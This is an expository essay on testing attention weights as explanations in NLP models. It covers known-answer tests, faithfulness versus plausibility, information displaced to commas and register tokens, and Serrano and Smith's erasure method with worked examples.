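# Testing attention explanations when no ground truth for importance exists

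## Attention weights as explanations, and the usual way to check an explanation

Attention is a neural network component that combines many vectors (lists of numbers) into one by taking a weighted sum, with new weights computed for every input. In a model that processes text, each vector belongs to a position in the text, so the weights seem to apply to words. People who build and study such models often read the weights as an explanation, taking the words with the highest weights to be the ones the model relied on. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have disputed that reading since 2019. Much of the dispute is about method, because a standard way to check an explanation requires cases where somebody already knows what the model had to use, and that knowledge is hard to get for an attention layer.

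### Scores, softmax, weighted sum

The attention mechanism was developed for machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed each source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a network that keeps one vector per source word and computes a new weighted sum of those vectors before producing each word of the translation.

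The text classifiers at the centre of the 2019 dispute apply the same idea near the end of the computation. Such a model first looks up a vector for each word. An encoder then turns the word vectors into representations, one vector $h_i$ for each position $i$, and passes them to the attention layer. The layer gives every representation a score, converts the scores into attention weights, and adds up the representations in those proportions. A last layer maps the sum to a class, such as "negative review". Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used the additive form of the score:

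$$u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i^\top c)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j^\top c)}, \qquad s = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

The model learns $W$, $b$ and $c$ in training, and they stay the same for every text. The dot product $u_i^\top c$ is the score, $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight, and $s$ is the sum that goes to the last layer. The fraction in the middle is the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. For example, if the positions "waste", "of" and "time" have scores of 2, 0 and 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, their total is 11.11, and the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all three would leave the weights unchanged. Because no weight is exactly zero, every representation contributes at least a little to the sum.

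*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) includes a query $Q$ in the additive score, which is $v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 Q)$. In question answering, $Q$ represents the question, so the same passage gets different weights under different questions. Serrano and Smith's classifiers have no question, so their score uses the learned vector $c$ without a query.

One consequence of the formula is easy to miss. In Serrano and Smith's models the last layer is linear up to a softmax of its own, so the raw score of class $k$ is

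$$w_k^\top s + b_k = \sum_i \alpha_i \,(w_k^\top h_i) + b_k$$

Position $i$'s contribution depends on both its attention weight and $w_k^\top h_i$, which the weight scales and which can be large, tiny or negative. A representation with a weight of 0.67 hardly changes the result if it contains nothing relevant to the class.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the architecture of most current language models, and with it a different score:

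$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

When a transformer layer attends over its own sequence, it computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position, each as a learned linear function of that position's representation. To update position $i$, the layer takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of every position $j$, divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$, applies the softmax, and sums the values with the resulting weights. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so without the division, long vectors would produce widely spaced scores. The softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one position, where its gradient, which training depends on, almost vanishes. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, presents this formula as a powerful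 and widely used variant of attention.

For anyone reading attention weights as an explanation, the number of weights matters more than the change of formula. A classifier with a single attention layer produces one list of weights per text, and the decision follows directly from it. Vaswani and colleagues' model runs eight attention computations ("heads") side by side in each layer, and the half that reads the source sentence has six such layers. For a sentence of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), each head fills a 20-by-20 table, so that half alone produces 48 tables and 19,200 weights. Each layer attends to the outputs of the layer below. Residual connections also add each layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the layer's attention weights. Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, a dissertation that builds on the 2019 paper,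 sees this abundance as an obstacle because an analyst must first decide which of the many mechanisms to treat as an explanation. Her own tests cover only the final attention layer of classifiers.

### How a picture becomes a ranking

Readers usually see attention weights as a heat-map, a copy of the text with each word shaded by its weight. Jain and Wallace show one for a film review that their model scored at 0.01, close to the most negative score possible. The review contains the phrase "what a waste of time", and they say the shading makes it tempting to hold "waste" largely responsible for the score.

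Reading darker shading as greater responsibility for the output is an inference, which Serrano and Smith state as a rule: if item $i$ has a higher weight than item $j$, then $i$ mattered more to the output than $j$. Applying the rule to all pairs gives an importance ranking, which orders the items by how much the output is said to depend on them. The ranking omits the size of the differences between weights, so 0.67 against 0.24 and 0.34 against 0.33 give the same order. It also doesn't show the direction of an item's influence, because attention weights have no sign. A word that pushed the model towards "negative" and a word that pushed against it can both rank near the top.

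Researchers have treated attention weights as measures of importance since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights and took the bright cells to show which source positions were more important for each translated word. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) reviews the arguments for and against this reading and still uses attention scores over the sentences of a legal case to explain the model's predictions. It checks these explanations by removing the top-scoring sentences and seeing how the predictions change.

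"Important" is hard to define. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide the credit for one prediction among the input features, and concludes that none is free of assumptions. Each method has to decide, for example, what it means for a feature to be absent or what to compare the prediction with. An attention ranking alone leaves these choices unspecified, so whoever tests it has to make them.

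### What exactly the ranking ranks

An attention heat-map can be read as making either of two claims. The stronger claim is that the weights rank the input words by how much the model's output depended on them, for example more on "waste" than on "movie". Jain and Wallace examine this claim because people who publish heat-maps usually imply it. The weaker claim, which concerns only the attention layer, is that the weights rank the representations the layer receives, whatever those representations contain. Serrano and Smith test this claim and describe it as the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet. Serrano later called it the most conservative hypothesis about attention's interpretability.

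A heat-map prints the weight of $h_i$ under word $i$, as if the representation were the word, even though an encoder is designed to mix information from other words into each representation. Without this mixing, called contextualisation, a model could hardly tell "not a waste" from "a waste". Bahdanau and colleagues say that each of their representations holds information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its position.

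How far information from each word spreads depends on the model's design, which Serrano and Smith varied deliberately. Some of their classifiers have a recurrent encoder that reads the whole sequence in both directions, so any word can affect any representation. Others have a convolutional encoder, which limits each representation to its own word and at most two neighbours on either side. The rest have no encoder. When one of these applies a single attention layer directly to the word vectors, the representation at position $i$ contains only word $i$, so the claim about representations and the claim about words are equivalent. In the other models, the claim about representations could be true while the claim about words is false.

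*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compares attention weights with word alignments from a conventional alignment tool. It reports that attention may pair words in ways that match neither the tool's output nor intuition, though the translations can still be good. The weight on a position does not necessarily apply to the word at that position.

In a transformer, the claim about representations must also specify a layer and a head. Weights in the fifth layer rank the outputs of the fourth, each of which already combines information that the first four layers have mixed repeatedly.

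### Faithful and plausible explanations

Part of the 2019 dispute was over the meaning of "explanation". In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that whether attention counts as explanation depends on how one defines the term, and that attention scores offer "an explanation; not the explanation". They have a point, so the term needs to be defined first.

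*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier papers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have either without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as whether an explanation convinces people, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation was faithful.

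Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the obvious test of a heat-map, asking people whether the highlighted words make sense, can only measure plausibility. People need the explanation because they cannot see what the model did, so they judge the highlights by what they would have looked at themselves. Correlating attention weights with highlights that annotators made by hand sounds more objective, but it has the same limitation, because a model may solve the task by a route no annotator would take. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) lists this correlation as a test of plausibility.

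Measuring whether an explanation helps its users does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect what the model used. The example is contrived, but any correlation between good-looking explanations and correct outputs has some of the same effect. Their practical concern is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of why the model made it.

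A faithful explanation can also look wrong. Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "a great waste of time" as positive because of the word "great". A heat-map that highlights "great" explains the error correctly, but a reader who considers "waste" the important word would score it as a failure. Serrano and Smith state that a model still counts as interpretable when its output is wrong, provided the explanation gives the true reasons for that output. Mistakes are often the outputs people most want explained, so a test that penalizes faithful explanations of them does more harm than good.

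Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so there is always some input on which it misleads. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and kinds of input. That seems right for attention too, but it doesn't settle what to measure faithfulness against.

### The known-answer test

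A familiar check is to build inputs whose important words are known in advance. Serrano describes the general form of such a known-answer test. Each item has a target, which is a label or word the model should produce, and some earlier words marked as evidence. The test's builder chooses items whose target nobody could reliably produce without information from at least one evidence word. A model that produces the target must therefore have used some of the evidence, and a good explanation method should point there.

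After the opening "The keys to the old cabinet", only the word "keys" determines that the next word should be "are" rather than "is". The explanation method scores all six words, which are then sorted from highest to lowest. The measure is the position of the first evidence word divided by the number of words. If "cabinet" comes first and "keys" second, the result is 2/6, or 0.33. The best possible value is one divided by the length, here 0.17, and the worst is 1. The baseline is a random ordering. With $k$ evidence words among $n$, the first appears on average at position $(n+1)/(k+1)$, which here is 3.5, or 0.58 of the list. A method whose average over many sentences is no better than chance has failed to identify the evidence words.

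As in the human highlighting that Jacovi and Goldberg warn against, a person still marks the words, but on a different basis. An annotator highlights "waste" in a film review because a reader would go by that word. "Keys" is marked because any system must use it to get the verb right other than by chance, however strange the system's inner workings are. Most reviews contain no word that a system must use, because several words would support the same verdict.

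The test works only if the model needs the evidence to answer. The text must contain no second clue, and the model must not have been able to memorise the sentence in training, a risk Serrano raises about test sentences that come from training data. The model must also answer correctly, because a wrong answer does not show whether it used the evidence. This restricts the test to correct answers, although a faithful method has to work on errors as well. Even when these conditions hold, we can conclude only that the model used some of the marked evidence, because the marks do not rank the evidence words by importance.

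The marked items must also be the items that the method ranks. This condition is rarely stated because it is so natural for most explanation methods, and a method that scores input words meets it automatically. Attention weights, however, rank representations, and the encoder may have moved the information from "keys" to another position before it reached the attention layer. What can an experimenter do when the marked items are not the ones being ranked?

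## Why labels on input words do not tell us which representations matter

An experimenter in this position would like to carry the marks, which are labels on words, over to the representations. Serrano argues that for most models nobody can do so, and gives this as her reason for testing attention by other means. The argument takes up only a few sentences of her dissertation. Spelled out, it has four premises:

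1. A known-answer test needs marks on the same items that the explanation method ranks.
2. Attention weights rank the representations that enter the attention layer.
3. The encoder may have moved a word's information to another position, or combined the information of several words at one position.
4. We have no independent way to find out where the information went.

If all four hold, a label on a word doesn't identify the representation that the model had to use, so we have no known correct answers to test attention against.

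By definition, a known-answer test needs labels and scores that apply to the same items, and attention ranks representations rather than input words. The claims that encoders move information between positions and that we can't reliably trace it are about trained networks, so they could be wrong. Labels on input words would carry over to representations if encoders kept each word's information at its own position, or if we had a reliable way to trace where it went. A later chapter of the same dissertation examines methods that score input words, and Serrano returns to known-answer tests there because the labels and scores apply to the same items.

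In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) accept that encoders can break the link between a representation and its word, both in transformers, whose layers mix information, and in recurrent models, whose attention weights apply to the encoder's state at each step. They still used the raw weights for their own recurrent model because methods for tracing encoder states back to words were only just appearing.

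### A comma that carries the verdict

A review classifier with a single attention layer might read the text "The film was terrible, she said", which has seven tokens including the comma. Only "terrible" reveals the verdict, so the builder of a known-answer test marks that word as important. But the encoder may have learned to copy a clause's sentiment into the representation of the comma that closes the clause, and to keep little of that sentiment in the adjective's representation.

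Two classifiers could both move the information from "terrible" to the comma but differ in their attention layers. As before, a position's contribution to the "negative" score is its attention weight times $w^\top h_i$. Model A puts most of its weight on the comma. Model B puts most of its weight on "terrible", where hardly any information is left, but $w^\top h_i$ is so large at the comma that a small weight there still decides the output. In both models, the other five positions share the remaining weight equally and contribute nothing.

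| | Weight on "terrible" | Weight on the comma | Contribution of "terrible" | Contribution of the comma | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.70 × 4 = 2.80 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.10 × 20 = 2.00 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

A random ordering would score 0.57 on average. Model A's attention weights correctly rank the comma first, but they get the worst possible score because they rank "terrible" last. Model B's weights rank the representations incorrectly and get the best possible score. The test can therefore penalize correct weights and reward incorrect ones, so a good score is no more reliable than a bad one.

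Moving the mark to the comma would fix the test, but only because the example stipulates what the encoder did. If the encoder had copied the sentiment to the comma and also left it at "terrible", moving the mark would not help. The builder marked "terrible" because no system could reach the verdict without that word. When two representations contain the verdict, the model needs only one of them, so neither meets that criterion. Someone who knew where both copies were would still have to find out which one the model used.

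### Sentiment stored at punctuation

Real language models do something close to this. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) tested Pythia-2.8b, a 2.8-billion-parameter transformer, on short stories about two people with opposite attitudes to parties. One story begins with a phrase such as "John hates parties," and ends, after an invitation to a gala, with "John feels very". Several attention heads that the model relied on for this task attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about John, and less to the words in it.

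Heavy attention to a comma could be an accident, so the team used activation patching, replacing the value vectors at chosen positions with those the model had computed for a story with the attitudes reversed. They also froze the attention weights so that the model couldn't stop attending to the altered commas. They then measured the gap between the model's raw scores for "excited" and "nervous" as the next word. Replacing the whole phrases, commas included, reduced the gap by 75%. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas reduced it by almost as much, 37%.

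The effect of punctuation, relative to that of the phrases before it, grew with the distance between the phrases and the question. In a version where each phrase ended in a full stop, the team inserted irrelevant sentences about hats between the phrases and the question. With no filler, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases. With 18 tokens of filler the ratio was 0.92, and with 22 it was 1.15.

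These stories are artificial, but the effect also appeared in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the sentiment component of the representations, the part along one direction in the vector space that separates positive from negative words. Removing it from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Removing it only at the commas, which nobody marking evidence words would have marked, lowered accuracy to 82%, a drop nearly half as large. Removing random directions from all tokens changed the results by less than 1%.

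Later experiments support the general finding, but how far it extends varies by model. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports question-answering tests in which the experimenters set chosen representations to zero. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, performance stayed high when they zeroed nearly everything except the full stops and question marks, and it collapsed when they zeroed only those. The collapse alone would be weak evidence, because a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the model met in training. But unfamiliar zeros do not explain why performance stayed high when nearly everything was zeroed. In DeepSeek, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers and necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but in no layer was it both sufficient and necessary.

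*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words from the input makes language models less accurate, especially on a test with long contexts. It interprets this as a sign that models store context at these "filler" tokens. But the deletions also remove whatever the words expressed and leave unnatural text, either of which could lower accuracy. The interventions on representations are better evidence because they leave the text intact.

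### Background patches that describe the whole image

Image models show a similar effect, which is visible in their attention maps. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that attention maps from most such models had bright spots in empty parts of the image, such as a plain background. The patches at those spots had output vectors about ten times as long as those of other patches. In DINOv2, the model they studied most closely, these outliers made up 2.37% of the patches and became distinct from the other patches around layer 15 of 40.

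To find out what information the outliers contained, the team trained small linear classifiers on single patches. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 22.8% of the time from an outlier and 41.7% of the time from a normal patch. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. But they contained more information about the image as a whole. A classifier could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy from one outlier, compared with 17.1% from one normal patch. For car models, the figures were 85.2% and 10.8%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, at 69.0% and 65.8%.

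Darcet and colleagues conclude that large, well-trained models learn to recognise patches with redundant content and reuse them to store information about the whole image. To test this, they trained models with "registers", extra input tokens that correspond to no part of the image. The outlier patches disappeared, as one would expect if the models had been using them for storage because they had no other place for it. A person who marked the aircraft's wing as the evidence would have had no reason to mark the piece of sky where the model stored the aircraft's type.

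Researchers have since found part of the mechanism. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons that write very large values into those patches. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) still explains registers as room for computations that would otherwise occupy redundant patches. Registers make attention maps smoother, but the patch labels still don't tell us which representations matter. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that a model may take its summary of the image from the registers, which don't correspond to any part of the image. The summary is then no longer a weighted mix of local patches alone.

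### How much of each word is left

The cases so far come from people who went looking for displaced information. To judge how common displacement is, we need measurements over all the positions in ordinary text. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports two such measurements on BERT, a 12-layer transformer language model from 2018. The texts were the 408 sentence pairs in the development set of a paraphrase corpus, with 21,723 tokens in total.

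They called the first measurement token identifiability. For each layer, they trained a function to predict a token's input vector from the representation at the same position. They then tested it on sentences not used in training. A token counted as identified if its own input vector was closer to the prediction than any other input vector in that text. Guessing would succeed 1.7% of the time. A linear function, with closeness measured by the angle between vectors, still identified 93% of tokens in the last layer.

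That number is high, but it may overstate how much information about the word remains. BERT's input vector for a token is the sum of a word vector, a position vector and a vector for the sentence the token belongs to, so a function could sometimes find the right token from what remains of its position information. Brunner and colleagues cite other work showing that BERT loses much of its information about position after layer 3, so position is unlikely to explain the whole result.

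The second measurement, Hidden Token Attribution, estimates how much each input token contributes to each representation. It asks how strongly the representation $h_j^{(l)}$ at position $j$ in layer $l$ responds to a small change in the input vector $x_i$ of token $i$, and divides by the total response to all tokens:

$$c_{i,j}^{(l)} = \frac{\left\lVert \partial h_j^{(l)} / \partial x_i \right\rVert}{\sum_k \left\lVert \partial h_j^{(l)} / \partial x_k \right\rVert}$$

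The values for one representation add up to 1. The share that a representation gets from its own token is $c_{j,j}^{(l)}$. It shrank steadily from layer to layer, while the proportion of positions where some other token contributed more grew:

| Layer | Median share from the position's own token | Positions where another token contributed more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
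| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Most of the contributions from other tokens came from close neighbours, though distant tokens contributed more in later layers. In one sentence, the representation of "long" in "long-term" drew mostly on "term" and also on the same words in the paired sentence.

The method uses gradients, so it describes the effect of tiny changes to the input. Swapping "terrible" for "wonderful" is a large change, and the model's response to it may not be proportional. The percentages estimate sensitivity rather than amounts of information.

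### The case for trusting the labels anyway

The same measurements support the main objection to Serrano's argument. In the last layer of BERT, a simple function could still match 93% of representations to their tokens, and in 70% of positions the position's own token was the largest contributor. The median share of a position's own token was 10.7%. The texts average about 53 tokens, so an equal division would give each token just under 2%.

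The architecture gives a reason to expect this. With residual connections, and leaving aside the rescaling that transformers also apply, the representation at position $j$ after $L$ layers is

$$h_j^{(L)} = x_j + \sum_{l=1}^{L} u_j^{(l)}$$

where $u_j^{(l)}$ is whatever layer $l$ added at that position. The original word vector is always one term of the sum. To get rid of it, later layers would have to add something that cancels it or drowns it out. If words stay at their own positions, a mark on "terrible" is at least a good guess at the representation to look for.

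This is a strong objection to the idea that information leaves one position and moves to another, since transformers probably copy information more often than they move it. But information does sometimes get lost. Vision transformers also have residual connections, yet Darcet and colleagues found outliers from which much of the information about the patch itself could no longer be recovered.

Copying a word's information to another position is enough to make labels on input words unreliable as an answer key. Token identifiability measures whether each position's own token is still recognisable there, but a known-answer test requires knowing every position that one word's information reached. If the model copies the verdict on a film from "terrible" to a comma, both tokens can still be recognisable at their own positions and count as successes in the 93%. That rate would not show that the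 model had made the copy or relied on it.

Being the largest single contributor also means little when the median share is 10.7%, because all the other tokens together account for almost 90%. Brunner and colleagues found that nouns, verbs and adjectives kept more of their own input than determiners, prepositions and conjunctions did. The objection is therefore stronger for the words that people tend to mark than for unremarkable words whose positions can hold more information from other words.

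Brunner and colleagues say that a token can gather context and still keep its identity, and that identifiability alone may not justify treating a representation as its word. That seems right. Serrano's premise requires only that the encoder *may* have moved the information, and an experimenter who cannot tell which sentences are affected cannot correct for it. Averaging over many sentences wouldn't help much either, because the errors need not be random. If a model regularly stores sentiment at commas, for example, the errors will bias the average in one direction.

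### Information that is present but unused

Perhaps we could find out which representations the information moved to and mark those instead. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's representations. Darcet and colleagues used probes to show that background patches held information about whole images, and the token identifiability test is also a probe. If a probe can predict the sentiment of a review from the comma's representation, it would seem we should mark the comma.

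A probe can succeed by using information that the model does not use. Suppose each representation consists of two numbers, and the last layer scores the class "negative" with $w = (0, 3)$, so it uses only the second number. The encoder writes the sentiment into the first number at the comma and into the second number at "terrible". A probe trained on the representations at commas will learn to use the first number and will classify every review correctly. But the last layer multiplies that number by zero, so we could reverse it in every review without changing any output, and it would be a mistake to move the mark from "terrible" to the comma because of the probe's success.

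Probes also tend to detect information in too many places. A single normal patch was nearly as good as an outlier for classifying ImageNet photographs, so a probe for the image's class would mark patches all over the image. The result also depends on the probe. When Brunner and colleagues compared BERT's representations with the input vectors without a trained function, identifiability fell steadily after layer 4. A linear function trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens in layers 11 and 12, even though functions trained on late layers did far better there. The information had changed form, and a probe trained on the old form missed much of it, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent.

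Interventions such as those of Tigges and colleagues avoid the main weakness of probes. When they altered the representations at the commas, the output changed, so the model must have been using something there. But the results also depend on the experimenter's choices. To alter only the sentiment in a representation, they first had to find the direction in which the model encoded it, and they tried several methods on the same model, Pythia-1.4b. On real reviews, a direction trained specifically to change the output reversed 53.5% of the model's verdicts, while one taken from the main axis of variation among the representations reversed 12.3%. Someone who used only the second method would have concluded that sentiment was stored mostly elsewhere or in another form.

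Labeling representations would also be circular. We can label "keys" using English grammar, regardless of what happens inside the model, but to label a comma's representation we would need an experiment on the model, with its own assumptions about what to replace and what to hold fixed. Comparing attention weights with the result of such an experiment can be informative, but we can't treat either as ground truth. So when we say we don't know which representations matter, we mean that we can gather evidence about where information went but have no knowledge of it that is independent of the kinds of experiment we want to check.

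### Where the labels survive

Serrano says that the ground truth is lost "in most model configurations", and the exceptions depend on how far the encoder can carry a word's information. In her classifiers without an encoder, each word's information stays in that word's own representation, so a label on the word applies fully to the representation and a known-answer test of attention would be legitimate. Some of her models attend first to the words in each sentence and then to the resulting sentence representations. In the version without encoders, a label on a word also carries over to the second level, as a label on the sentence that contains the word.

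With a narrow window, a label on an input word is still usable but less precise. In Serrano's convolutional classifiers, which include two neighbours on either side, the information from one word can reach five positions, including that of an adjacent comma. We can mark all five and say that the model must have used at least one. In a text of 104 words, the average length in one of her datasets, a random ordering would on average reach the first of the five after about 17% of the list, compared with about 50% for a single marked position. An attention ranking therefore has less room to beat chance, and a good result would be weaker evidence of which representation mattered. Each further convolutional layer of the same kind would add four positions, so ten layers would cover 41.

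Recurrent encoders have no such limit on how far a word's information can move, so a label on a word doesn't rule out any representation. Serrano cites earlier work on translation in which such encoders shifted a word's information to the next position. She suspects that her own recurrent classifiers spread the evidence over many positions, which would fit the large number of representations she had to erase before their decisions changed.

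In a transformer, too, each representation can draw on any input word from the first layer on. The first layer's attention ranks word vectors that have not yet been mixed, so labels on words do apply to them. But many layers separate its weights from the output, and a word's information can bypass them through the residual connection and be used in a later layer. A label therefore shows that the model needed the word, but not that it needed it in layer 1. In BERT's later layers, mixing is mostly local on average, but blurring the labels over nearby words, as one might for a convolution, would not work for the special token at the start of the input, on which BERT bases its classifications. That token's representation drew mainly on tokens around the boundary between the two sentences, some 30 positions away.

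In GPT-2 and Pythia, unlike in BERT, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In "The keys to the old cabinet", the information that "keys" is plural can therefore be in the representation at "keys" or at any of the four words after it. Labeling "keys" as the important word rules out only one of the six representations, the one at "The".

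## Erasing one representation at a time

An experimenter can remove one representation and see how the output changes, even without knowing in advance which representations the model had to use. The representation's importance is then defined as the size of that change. This definition needs no labels, so it can be applied to the representation of a comma as easily as to that of an adjective.

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) turned the idea into a general method. They erased words, hidden units and single components of word vectors, and scored each by the relative change in the correct label's log-probability when it was removed. One test sentence for their sentiment classifiers was "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", whose correct label was negative. Removing "revelatory" improved one classifier's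 prediction, so the word got a score of -0.90, the lowest in their list for that classifier.

A score like this helps find the causes of errors, but it measures how much a word helps the model get the right answer. A faithful explanation has to account for the output the model actually gave. Serrano and Smith therefore compare the output after an erasure with the model's original output and ignore the correct label. By their measure, "revelatory" would count as important because removing it had a large effect.

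Some recent work treats the effects of erasure as the truth about importance. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) removes random subsets of tokens, measures how a language model's generation responds, and uses the results as "ground-truth for influence" to learn how much to rely on each attention head. These results are correct by definition if influence means the effect of exactly this kind of removal, but removing tokens in another way might give different results.

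### Zeroing, renormalising and rerunning

Serrano and Smith erase at the final attention layer of a trained classifier, in three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and keep the representations $h_j$, the attention weights $\alpha_j$ and the output distribution $p$ over the classes.
2. Set the weight of the chosen item $i$ to zero, and divide the other weights by $1-\alpha_i$ so that they sum to 1 again.
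3. Add up the unchanged representations with the new weights, and run only the last layer on the result to get a new distribution $q$.

The erasure replaces the original sum $s$ with

$$s' = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_i}\, h_j$$

Erasing a representation at the attention layer leaves every other representation unchanged, which separates the attention layer's work from the encoder's. Suppose we instead deleted the word "terrible" from the text "The film was terrible, she said". The encoder would compute new representations for the other words and the comma, and the attention layer would compute new weights for them. If the encoder had copied information about the verdict into the comma's representation, the deletion would remove it from there too, and we would credit "terrible" with an effect that came through the comma.

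*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* takes attention scores to be about input tokens, so it removes the top-scoring token from the input. Deleting text makes sense as a test of that claim, which is stronger than the claim that the scores are about representations.

They renormalise because the last layer has only ever received weighted averages. If we zeroed a weight of 0.5 and left the others alone, they would sum to 0.5, and the resulting vector would be half as long as the average of the remaining representations. Serrano and Smith wanted to avoid shrinking the sum towards zero in a way that never happened in training. (Whether a renormalised sum is itself off-distribution is a separate worry.)

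With softmax attention, renormalising also gives exactly the weights the layer would have computed without the erased representation.

A little algebra shows what determines the effect. The original sum is $s = \alpha_i h_i + (1-\alpha_i)s'$, so

$$s - s' = \alpha_i\,(h_i - s')$$

Erasing an item and renormalising the remaining weights changes the attention output by the item's weight times the difference between its representation and the weighted average of the rest. Even an item with a high weight has no effect if its representation equals that average. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) derives the same relation for sets of tokens in language models. Without renormalising, the change would be $\alpha_i h_i$, which doesn't depend on the other items.

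### Measuring the change in the output

Serrano and Smith use two measures. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares the whole distributions $p$ and $q$ by way of their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between $p$ and $q$ is 0 when the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, its maximum is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, which it reaches when no class has positive probability in both. Swapping $p$ and $q$ does not change it.

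The other measure, the decision flip, records only whether $p$ and $q$ have different top-scoring classes. People usually read a heat-map as an explanation of the class the model chose, so a flip is closer to what they want to know. But the measure is coarse. On a ten-point rating scale, it treats a change from 8 to 9 the same as a change from 1 to 10, and it doesn't register a large loss of confidence if the top class stays the same.

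Either measure needs something to compare it with, because a divergence of 0.01 means little by itself. Serrano and Smith compare the item with the highest attention weight, $i^*$, with another item $r$ that they draw at random from the same text. For each text they compute

$$\Delta \mathrm{JS} = \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\{i^*\}}) - \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\{r\}}), \qquad \Delta\alpha = \alpha_{i^*} - \alpha_r$$

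and plot one against the other. If attention weights rank importance correctly, $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$ should never be negative. One would also hope to see it grow with $\Delta\alpha$, although a ranking alone doesn't promise that.

### An example with three items

In a hypothetical example, a classifier chooses between classes A and B using three items with attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Before weighting, the items contribute 0, 2 and -1 to the log-odds of A (the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's). The weighted total is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × (-1) = 0.4, so the classifier predicts A with a probability of 0.60.

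| Erased item | New weights of the others | New log-odds | Probability of A | JS divergence (nats) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.40 | 0.60 | – | A |
| Item 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.005 | A |
| Item 2 | 0.71, 0.29 | -0.29 | 0.43 | 0.014 | B |
| Item 3 | 0.63, 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.004 | A |

Only erasing item 2 flips the decision, and its divergence is about three times that of item 1, which has the highest attention weight. If the random draw picks item 2, $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$ is about -0.010 at a weight difference of 0.2. If it picks item 3, $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$ is about +0.001 at a weight difference of 0.3, and attention appears to have ranked items 1 and 3 correctly.

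Item 1 pushes towards neither class, yet erasing it doubles the log-odds, because renormalising redistributes its weight to the other two items. If we zeroed its weight and left the others alone, the log-odds would stay at 0.4 and the divergence would be 0. So whether item 1 matters depends on whether the experimenter renormalises.

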